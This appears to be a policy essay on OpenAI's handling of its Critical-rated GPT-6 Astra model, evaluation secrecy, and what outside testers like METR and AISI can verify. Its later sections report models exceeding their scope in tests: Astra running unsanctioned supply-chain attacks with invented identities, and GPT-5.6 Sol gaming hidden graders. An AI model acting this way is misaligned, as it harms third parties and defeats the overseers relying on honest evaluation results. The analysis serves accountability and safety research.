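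OpenAI sells the hacking ability that it classed as dangerous. Forlini reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. A model that is better at hacking is a better product for cybersecurity customers, which gives OpenAI a motive to release such models quickly and to advertise how powerful they are. Even a Critical rating can therefore also help OpenAI commercially. However, OpenAI withheld the most valuable features from most customers at launch.

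The delays are the best evidence that the framework constrains the company at all. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its newest models, and it describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of this size. The lasting burden is monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Constantin overstates this as "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored models accounted for half the computing OpenAI uses to run models, monitoring would add 10% to that computing, and less to the company's total, which also includes training.

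It is harder to tell how much of the delay was due to the framework, because an embarrassing break-in under outside investigation would have slowed almost any company. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it also said that the incident had shown how urgent they were. A clearer test would be whether OpenAI delays a model that crosses a threshold when there has been no recent incident and a rival's launch is a week away.

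OpenAI's rules also allow rivals' choices to affect the decision. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, subject to the conditions described earlier, including that doing so must not meaningfully raise overall risk. That condition is easiest to meet when a rival has already made the dangerous capabilities available to everyone, so it restrains OpenAI least when the situation is worst. If several developers have such a clause, the least careful company can set the level for all of them. For example, if three developers' safeguards rate 9, 7 and 3 out of 10 and the first two have the clause, each may drop to just above 3.

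OpenAI's requirement to announce any such change publicly is the better protection, because customers and governments could object. But whenever the advisory group judges whether safeguards suffice, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rival models past the same thresholds and what is publicly known of their safeguards. OpenAI doesn't require an announcement for this, so a group that gives the baseline a lot of weight could accept weaker safeguards without invoking the clause. OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't rely on the clause or the baseline, and describe safeguards that got stronger.

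Anthropic's policy has moved further in this direction. Its 2023 promise to pause applied regardless of what other developers did, but since the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, its commitment to delay has depended on its lead over competitors and on their safety measures. The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. This argument is serious, since a promise too damaging for any company to keep would have been worth little.

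If every company promises to wait only when it has proof that the others are being careful, and nobody can supply that proof, nobody waits. In August, OpenAI paused without any commitment from its rivals, which shows that a company can manage a short pause alone. Pachocki used the occasion to call for tools to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries", which suggests he didn't think a company could manage a long pause alone. OpenAI has since proposed that governments help by changing incentives and monitoring compliance. A company that wants rules for everyone may be sincere or may be excusing itself in advance, and readers can't tell which from the proposal.

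### The dispute over the preparedness team

While OpenAI was deciding about Astra, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI had split the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams and regarded this as streamlining before a stock market flotation.

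The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. In both, separate people are responsible for separate dangers. The accounts disagree about whether those people still form a team, which an outsider can't settle. For a release decision, it matters whether somebody below the chief executive puts the evidence from all three areas together, because dangers can combine, as when a model's hacking skill lets it defeat the controls on every other risk. In OpenAI's account, Jain is in a position to see such combinations, and the advisory group should be as well. But the group depends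 on reports that others write, and a danger that falls between two specialists' areas might appear in neither report.

If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI broke up the team at a poor time, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and just before it first classified a model as Critical. Astra's classification is some evidence that the work continued competently even if the team was broken up.

### The unpublished rewrite

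OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment. It said it needed a broader approach than the current document and intended to involve outside organisations. As of early December 2026, the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest.

In 2025, OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but a review didn't have to lead to any changes. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that update is now clearly late. Under the legal companion's stricter timetable, OpenAI must publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. That deadline starts only when OpenAI makes a change, so it doesn't require OpenAI to finish the late update by any particular date.

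Waiting a few months to rewrite the rules is defensible, because if OpenAI had rushed the rewrite with a powerful model waiting, it could have fitted the new standard to the safeguards it already had. But OpenAI has since released further Critical models under a framework that still contains the sentence "We do not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability".

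## Why outsiders cannot check a verdict whose evaluations are unpublished

Outsiders can't repeat the tests behind OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is below High in AI self-improvement. One uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's private research code, and another requires code for OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra scored below the cut-off for High on the debugging test, but its discussion of the result doesn't state the cut-off.

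An outsider would need seven things to check a verdict like this. The table lists them and shows how much of each OpenAI has disclosed in Astra's system card.

| What a checker needs | Status | What OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|---|
| The cut-off for each test | Published for biology, withheld for self-improvement | Numbers for all eight current biology tests and where they came from; no number in the discussion of the debugging test |
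| The test items | Mostly withheld | Descriptions of the tests; the biology data and internal bugs are private, but several hacking benchmarks are public |
| The elicitation | Summarised | Tools, time and helper agents for some tests; few exact prompts |
| The full scores | Summarised | Totals and charts, but no results for each question and attempt |
| The reasoning | Summarised | Short reasons for each verdict, but not the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
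| The safeguard tests | Summarised | Refusal and detection rates; the biological attack scenarios and the full Safeguards Report are private |
| The model version | Summarised | Labels for some results from pre-release or helpful-only versions, but no account of how these differ from the released model |

OpenAI calls the safeguards part of the card a "public summary" of the internal Safeguards Report behind the decision. Readers therefore have less evidence than the people who decided, and they can't tell whether the missing details would strengthen or weaken the case for release.

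Readers can easily overlook which version of a model was tested. SecureBio's knowledge scores for Astra come from a pre-release version, and OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. SpaceXAI avoided much of this uncertainty in its model card for Grok 4.6 by reporting results for the final released version unless otherwise stated.

Honest mistakes are also harder for outsiders to find when a test is private. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had run the test with a wrong setting. OpenAI disclosed the error itself. If a wrong setting had lowered Astra's score on a private test of dangerous abilities, nobody outside the company could have found the error by rerunning the test.

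### The argument and its limits

The argument that outsiders can't check such a verdict has three premises:

1. The verdict depends on the facts in the table.
2. To check it, people must see those facts, reproduce them, or trust someone independent who has.
3. When the evaluations are unpublished and no independent person has examined them, the public can do none of these things.

The dependence in the first premise is a matter of degree. If a model falls far short of any plausible cut-off, the exact cut-off hardly matters. But a reader needs the scores and some idea of the elicitation to know that it did.

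A company's record can make its verdict more believable. OpenAI, for example, rated Astra Critical when it could have argued for High, which is a reason to think it doesn't simply choose the convenient answer. But a good record can't substitute for checking the verdict, because an honest company can still use a test that an unsafe model would pass.

The third premise is often only partly true. Outside testers with privileged access examined some of Astra's abilities in biology and hacking. But OpenAI reports only its own tests in the section on self-improvement, so the argument is strongest there.

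A verdict whose evaluations are unpublished is unverified, but it may still be true. To take an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a new model is below a threshold. Suppose also that the company would announce "below" 98% of the time if the model were below the threshold and 50% of the time if it were not. The announcement should then raise the reader's confidence to about 95%. If better tests cut the rate of false announcements to 5%, the same announcement would raise it to over 99%. Even an unchecked announcement therefore has some value, but a reader who can't see the tests doesn't know which rate of false announcements to assume.

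### Why a verdict is easier to refute than to confirm

One working exploit refutes the claim that a model can't write exploits. Outsiders can also refute the reasoning behind a verdict without showing that the model is dangerous. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes how researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities was correct, but its tests had not established it.

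The same critique compares scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 from the previous version, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. The difference between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anyone who saw only Anthropic's scores would have badly underestimated both models.

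Researchers could make these comparisons because they had access to both the tests and the models. Outsiders have a much harder time confirming that a model *lacks* an ability, because failed attempts may only show that the safeguards worked. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when it tested Claude Fable 5. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the system switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on about 8% of the tasks in its index, so the published score combines the abilities of two models. Outsiders couldn't test the related Claude Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

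Some safeguards are also hard to notice. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, reports that Anthropic added a safeguard that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider who gets a poor answer on such a task can't tell whether the model is weak or the safeguard is active. SpaceXAI promises that Grok 4.6 never silently lowers performance in this way.

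According to Astra's own figures, vetted security users get a complete proof-of-concept exploit almost forty times as often as ordinary users do, so a researcher who tested Astra through an ordinary account could badly underestimate its ability.

Refuting a verdict is also much harder in some areas than in others. A hacker can demonstrate an exploit on a spare computer. Somebody would have to attempt something dangerous and probably illegal to show that a model helps novices make a pathogen. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily show that Astra is High in self-improvement, because OpenAI defines that level by the model's effect on its own researchers. The lack of a refutation is therefore fairly good evidence for a cybersecurity verdict, once enough skilled people have tried to refute it, but weak evidence for a verdict in the other two areas.

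Tests that a company runs but doesn't report are another problem. Suppose a model's true capability is above a cut-off, but a noisy test scores it below the cut-off 20% of the time. A company that ran the test five times would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one low score. If it published only that score, the result would look like an ordinary rule-out. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and warn that similar problems could arise in safety testing. OpenAI did the opposite in one of Astra's biology tests, reporting the higher of two scores.

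A company that publishes no results may not have run the test at all, and outsiders often can't tell whether it did, as with GPT-5.4 Pro. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which developers disclose whether they tested earlier versions without reporting the results. That helps if they answer truthfully, but outsiders can't easily prove that an unreported test exists.

### What the reasons for secrecy cover

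Some biology material would be dangerous to publish. A list of the mistakes novices make, with the correct answers, would give them a useful manual. OpenAI keeps three detailed scenarios for biological attacks private for this reason, though it has shown them to selected outsiders. The same danger justifies withholding transcripts of dangerous answers and working jailbreaks, but not cut-offs or total scores. OpenAI publishes both cut-offs and total scores for biology, which is probably the area where details are most sensitive.

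Publishing questions can also contaminate a test for later models. This is a good reason to keep questions private while a test is in use, but not after the developer has retired it. Even while the test is in use, the developer can release one sample question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that a single example would show readers what the test involves while keeping much of the benefit of a private test. Developers can also put a *canary* in test files, a unique string that other companies can use to exclude the files from training, provided they search for it.

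The strongest reason for secrecy is that some flaws are unpatched. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, 21 of the 22 flaws were not yet public, so naming the affected software could have helped attackers. OpenAI also did not disclose which browser and operating system Astra broke or how the exploits worked. Once the makers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the updates, this reason no longer applies, and OpenAI could let other experts check its most important evidence for the Critical verdict.

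The 41 bugs, OpenAI's hardware and perhaps some of its elicitation methods are trade secrets. Partners also have interests to protect, since one biology test uses unpublished data from Velocity Bio, a company that makes laboratory tests for drug discovery, and another uses results that academics have yet to publish. Some of the safeguard tests use users' conversations, which OpenAI should keep private.

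None of these reasons applies to the cut-off for the debugging test. Publishing "85%" or "90%" wouldn't reveal any code, teach a model how to fix a bug, or help an attacker. The same is true of the range of answers from the 14 experts who advised on the Critical biology cut-offs, and of a sentence explaining how the tested version differed from the released one. OpenAI may not have thought these details important.

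### What developers could publish without the test items

The best-developed remedy is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the danger being tested for, how testers built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, the results, comparison with humans, and interpretation. Developers should state beforehand what score would rule an ability in or out. They should also state what evidence would overturn their conclusion, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed.

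Under STREAM, a developer can leave dangerous details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust the body, but they no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a hopeless test. The standard also leaves out human uplift studies and expert attacks, which often provide better evidence than question sets. Even an excellent report may not let outsiders repeat a test that used a private version of the model. Still, readers are more likely to notice that a test is hopeless if the developer has described it properly. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing regulations and frameworks gave no guidance on rigorous reporting, so a voluntary standard at least gives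 developers something to follow.

Committing to cut-offs in advance would address a different worry, that a developer might choose them to suit a model's scores. OpenAI introduced three new Critical biology tests in the same card that reports Astra's scores on them. It had been working on replacement tests before it began testing Astra, and its framework calls for setting cut-offs in advance. But the card gives no date for the new cut-offs, so readers can't confirm that OpenAI chose 0.75 for the coronavirus test before it saw Astra score 0.45.

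A company can prove that it set its cut-off before testing without revealing the cut-off until after the release. Before testing, it writes down its tests, cut-offs and planned number of attempts in a file, and adds a long random string. It then runs the file through a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short code, and publishes the code. After the release it publishes the file, and anyone can run the same program to check that the code matches, because changing even one digit of the file would produce a different code. The random string prevents outsiders from guessing the cut-off by trying every likely number. *Evaluation Cards* asks developers to report whether they used this method, called a cryptographic commitment.

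This method would show that OpenAI hadn't moved the cut-off, but not that the cut-off was sensible. A dishonest company could also prepare several files and reveal only the convenient one, so each company would have to publish every code in a numbered public list. The same method could work for exploits. OpenAI could publish a code for the browser exploit now and reveal the exploit after the flaw is fixed, which would prove that the file hadn't changed in between.

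Developers could also release detailed scores without the questions. OpenAI could number its 41 bugs and publish, for each, how many attempts Astra made, how many succeeded and how long the original researcher took. If the nine bugs Astra failed to fix were the ones that took people several days, readers would learn something about its limits that the 78% average doesn't show. If Astra instead fixed those bugs on some attempts but not others, a user who kept retrying might get nearly all 41 fixed.

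Readers would still have to trust OpenAI to report the scores truthfully and grade the answers correctly. Outsiders can find and fix grading errors in a public test, but not in OpenAI's private ones. OpenAI did this with SEC-bench Pro, a public test of finding flaws in browser engines. It discovered that the grading program couldn't identify the causes of those flaws accurately enough, built a better grader, and reported the improvement to the test's maintainer.

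### How much developers disclose

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to three 2025 reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of their time. For most tests, two analysts independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then discussed the judgements and sent them to the companies for comment.

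The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. The equivalent figures were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers combined the best reporting on each criterion from all three reports, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied, eight of them fully, so developers could improve considerably by copying one another. But no report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusions. These are among the things outsiders most need to check a claim that a dangerous capability has been ruled out.

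Such details can change how a result looks. OpenAI used an early version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them in its recommended format, which is harder because a model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. A reader who didn't know how much the format mattered could still have concluded from the equal scores that o3 was no better at virology.

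Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When researchers added human experts' scores from other sources, they found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison was imperfect because the humans had taken a harder version of the test. The original comparison showed that Gemini had improved but gave readers little idea of whether its ability was worrying.

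Reviewers can set stricter or looser standards for what counts as disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "elicitation setup" among the methods that OpenAI disclosed for its biology tests, with maximum verbosity (the setting for the longest answers) as the example. That setting is useful to know, but an outsider couldn't repeat the test from it alone.

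In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rated the transparency of 13 companies on a 100-point scale, covering topics from training data to the effects of their models. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six, including Anthropic. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

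The researchers changed many of their criteria and added new companies between the two editions, so some of the fall comes from changes in what they measured. They also found that companies disclosed many evaluations of abilities and risks but often gave little detail about methods, and that outsiders generally couldn't repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, though its focus on business customers may give it stronger reasons to.

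Simula's researchers found similar problems in Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models. Outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because these depended on private methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did, but less than it once had. When Simula published the analysis, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export order, so nobody could use them.

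AI agents have even less documentation. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index with 1,350 entries about agents. The researchers found no public information for 198 of them, and the gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with their surroundings. Developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. A card for the underlying model doesn't fill this gap, because an agent's tools and permissions can make the same model more dangerous.

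Longer documents don't necessarily solve the problem. For *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and their supporting pages. They found that companies often ran different tests, or the same test with different settings, so the cards contained little evidence for direct comparisons. In their related collection, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, Astra's entry lists 28,000 words, and a reader could finish them all without learning the cut-off for the debugging test.

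Some companies promise little disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chipmaker Nvidia 43% for transparency about evaluation results. Nvidia commits to warning other developers about severe hazards, but the reviewers found no commitment to notify governments.

### Late and missing system cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet, but published no safety report with it. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. A short model card followed weeks later, but one expert, Peter Wildeford, thought it contained too little to verify Google's safety commitments (Dataconomy, 2025). The report that STREAM later examined was dated 27 June, about three months after the launch, which was too late for outside criticism of the evidence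 to influence the original decision.

Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. That saves work, but extra training can make models in the same family behave quite differently. Critics also objected to Meta's model card for Llama 4, which was about as short as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That may have been a reasonable use of its rules, but outsiders needed evidence to check that verdict too.

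xAI's record has been uneven. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and claimed to have tested the model internally, but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 it published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers tests related to weapons, hacking and manipulation. The company, by then also called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 in July without a card, as Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported. It published one for Grok 4.6 in August. Campsie and colleagues describe that as the first extensive card for any Grok model, which gives the April card too little credit. A company that published one for Grok 4.20 could presumably have done so for Grok 4.5, and without it readers couldn't even see what safety claims the company was making.

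A published card can also lack a whole assessment. In May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework set out risk tiers for four dangers, including loss of control over a model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, later found that OpenAI had published no tiers with GPT-5.6 or Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. The Astra card has long sections on alignment and monitoring, which are relevant to loss of control. But without a published tier, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned one privately or not at all.

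## What outside testers, auditors and laws can establish

When a developer won't publish its evidence, outside reviewers can sometimes examine it on the public's behalf. What they can confirm depends on the access the developer grants. A developer's claim about a threshold is that its tests measured what the model can do, that the results put the model above or below the threshold, and, if the model is above it, that the safeguards are good enough.

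### What each kind of access can confirm

| Access | What outsiders can confirm | What they still can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | That the model has an ability, or that somebody can get past its safeguards | That an ability is absent, because a refusal can look like weakness |
| A model with filters off, or a helpful-only model | How capable the model is, including a rule-out if there is enough time | Whether the safeguards work |
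| The model's written reasoning | Many cases of cheating or of recognising a test | Anything the model worked out without writing it down |
| Internal documents and results | Whether the developer's evidence supports its verdict | Whether the developer left something out |
| Staff interviews and a desk at the company | How the model performs in real research, and how monitoring and account bans work in practice | Little in principle, but the public must trust the visitor |

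People who test only the public product may not know which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% when outsiders ran the programming benchmark ProgramBench on Claude Fable 5.

Testing through a developer's private interface is better, but the tests can still be too easy to measure how much a model can do. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 but could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on background trends and a little information from Anthropic.

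When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic. Anthropic provided the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR ran only a few tests of its own. As models become too capable for outsiders' tests to measure, outsiders depend more on what the developer tells them, so access to internal records becomes more important than access to the model.

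### The UK institute's tests of Astra

The UK's AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, as its hardest cyber test, and the test has produced some of the strongest outside evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks but planted none in this one, so a model had to discover a route that the builders didn't know about. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results that AISI published on 1 December 2026.

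| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said these results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical in cybersecurity. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

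Twelve successes in twelve runs mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. But all twelve runs had the same target, and one of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical concerns exploits in "many" hardened systems. The result better fits the other condition, a novel attack on a hardened target by a model given only a high-level goal. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. However, the network had no defenders, so it arguably wasn't fully hardened. A real security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the intruder. The setup error also leaves some doubt about whether the models could have completed the whole attack from the intended starting point.

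The result is little help in judging whether OpenAI should have released either model, because OpenAI had already rated both as Critical and based its case for release on safeguards, which AISI had switched off. The test therefore confirmed the part of OpenAI's claim that the company had the least reason to exaggerate. AISI's July search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 was more relevant to a release decision.

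AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. OpenAI could therefore have seen the result before the release, but the public saw it two weeks after the release, and about three months after GPT-6 Astra was released.

Another AISI test conflicts with OpenAI's own evidence. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it attacked anything outside the task. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people then install. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a typical run, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented fake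 people to submit it. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as permission.

OpenAI had found the opposite order in a test informed by the Hugging Face incident. Its launch announcement for Astra reported that Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The difference may come from the scenarios or the instructions. When AISI stated more plainly that anything not listed was off limits, full attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke them fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. AISI also used AI models to simulate the whole environment, and it acknowledges that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised this. Neither test measures how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but together they show that Astra's zero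 rate in OpenAI's test doesn't hold in similar situations. AISI ran its tests before Astra's release and published the results 25 days after it.

### METR's three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) used its standard software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

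| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

These figures are a problem for the proposal to halt development once a model's time horizon passes two months of full-time work, or about 350 hours. By the standard method, Sol was far below that limit. If cheating counted as success, Sol could have been near or past the limit, and if METR left out the cheating attempts, the confidence interval included the limit. The evaluator would need to decide in advance how to count cheating.

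METR still judged that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI had gone further and found Sol below *High*, and METR gave no view on that in its post. A reader told only that an independent evaluator agreed with OpenAI could easily miss the difference.

METR also found Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and shared reports of it. METR wrote that if a later model appeared to misbehave less, training might only have taught it to avoid detection. METR said a traditional test before release can't show whether that has happened, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

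### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can also check the developer's argument instead of repeating its tests. METR has done this for Anthropic several times, and its reviews show that a developer's conclusion may be right even when the published argument for it is weak.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other private material. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise them, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that Anthropic didn't have when it decided to release the model.

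In May, METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said that, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

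This example shows what an outside review can add. A member of the public could have objected to surveying staff but could hardly have found the miscounted answer. The review was also slow. It covered a report from February, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that its conclusions do not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

METR got much more access to Anthropic in the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and saw data on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work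 probably caused most of the speed-up.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

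In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but it left out how close the company thought it was to the threshold. Readers learned this only because an outsider had also seen the non-public version.

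The public still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's explanation was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public now has two organisations' opinions instead of one, which is an improvement, but it has little more of the evidence.

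### What the developer still controls

The terms of METR's work in 2026 varied a good deal.

| METR's work | Access | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning, questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally block conclusions that depended on private information |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days with the model, benchmark scores, questionnaire, one interview | Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it |
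| Anthropic's misalignment report, October | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| AI acceleration at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had |

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) likewise reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers' conclusions did not change.

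A veto can distort the public record even if the developer rarely uses it. If a developer commissions ten reviews and blocks the two worst, readers see eight favourable reviews and no sign of the others. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that Anthropic hasn't done this with METR's reviews, but readers can't know that about every tester. A rule that testers may always disclose that a review took place, and whether the company blocked any of it, would burden developers very little.

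Testing periods are also short. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and SecureBio produced its first biology findings in the same time. Four days can be enough to show that a model has a capability, as AISI's twelve successes did, but it is rarely enough to show that a model lacks one.

A paid tester has a conflict of interest because it may want the developer to hire it again. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, which removes that motive. But an unpaid tester still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, and it needs other funding to employ enough people.

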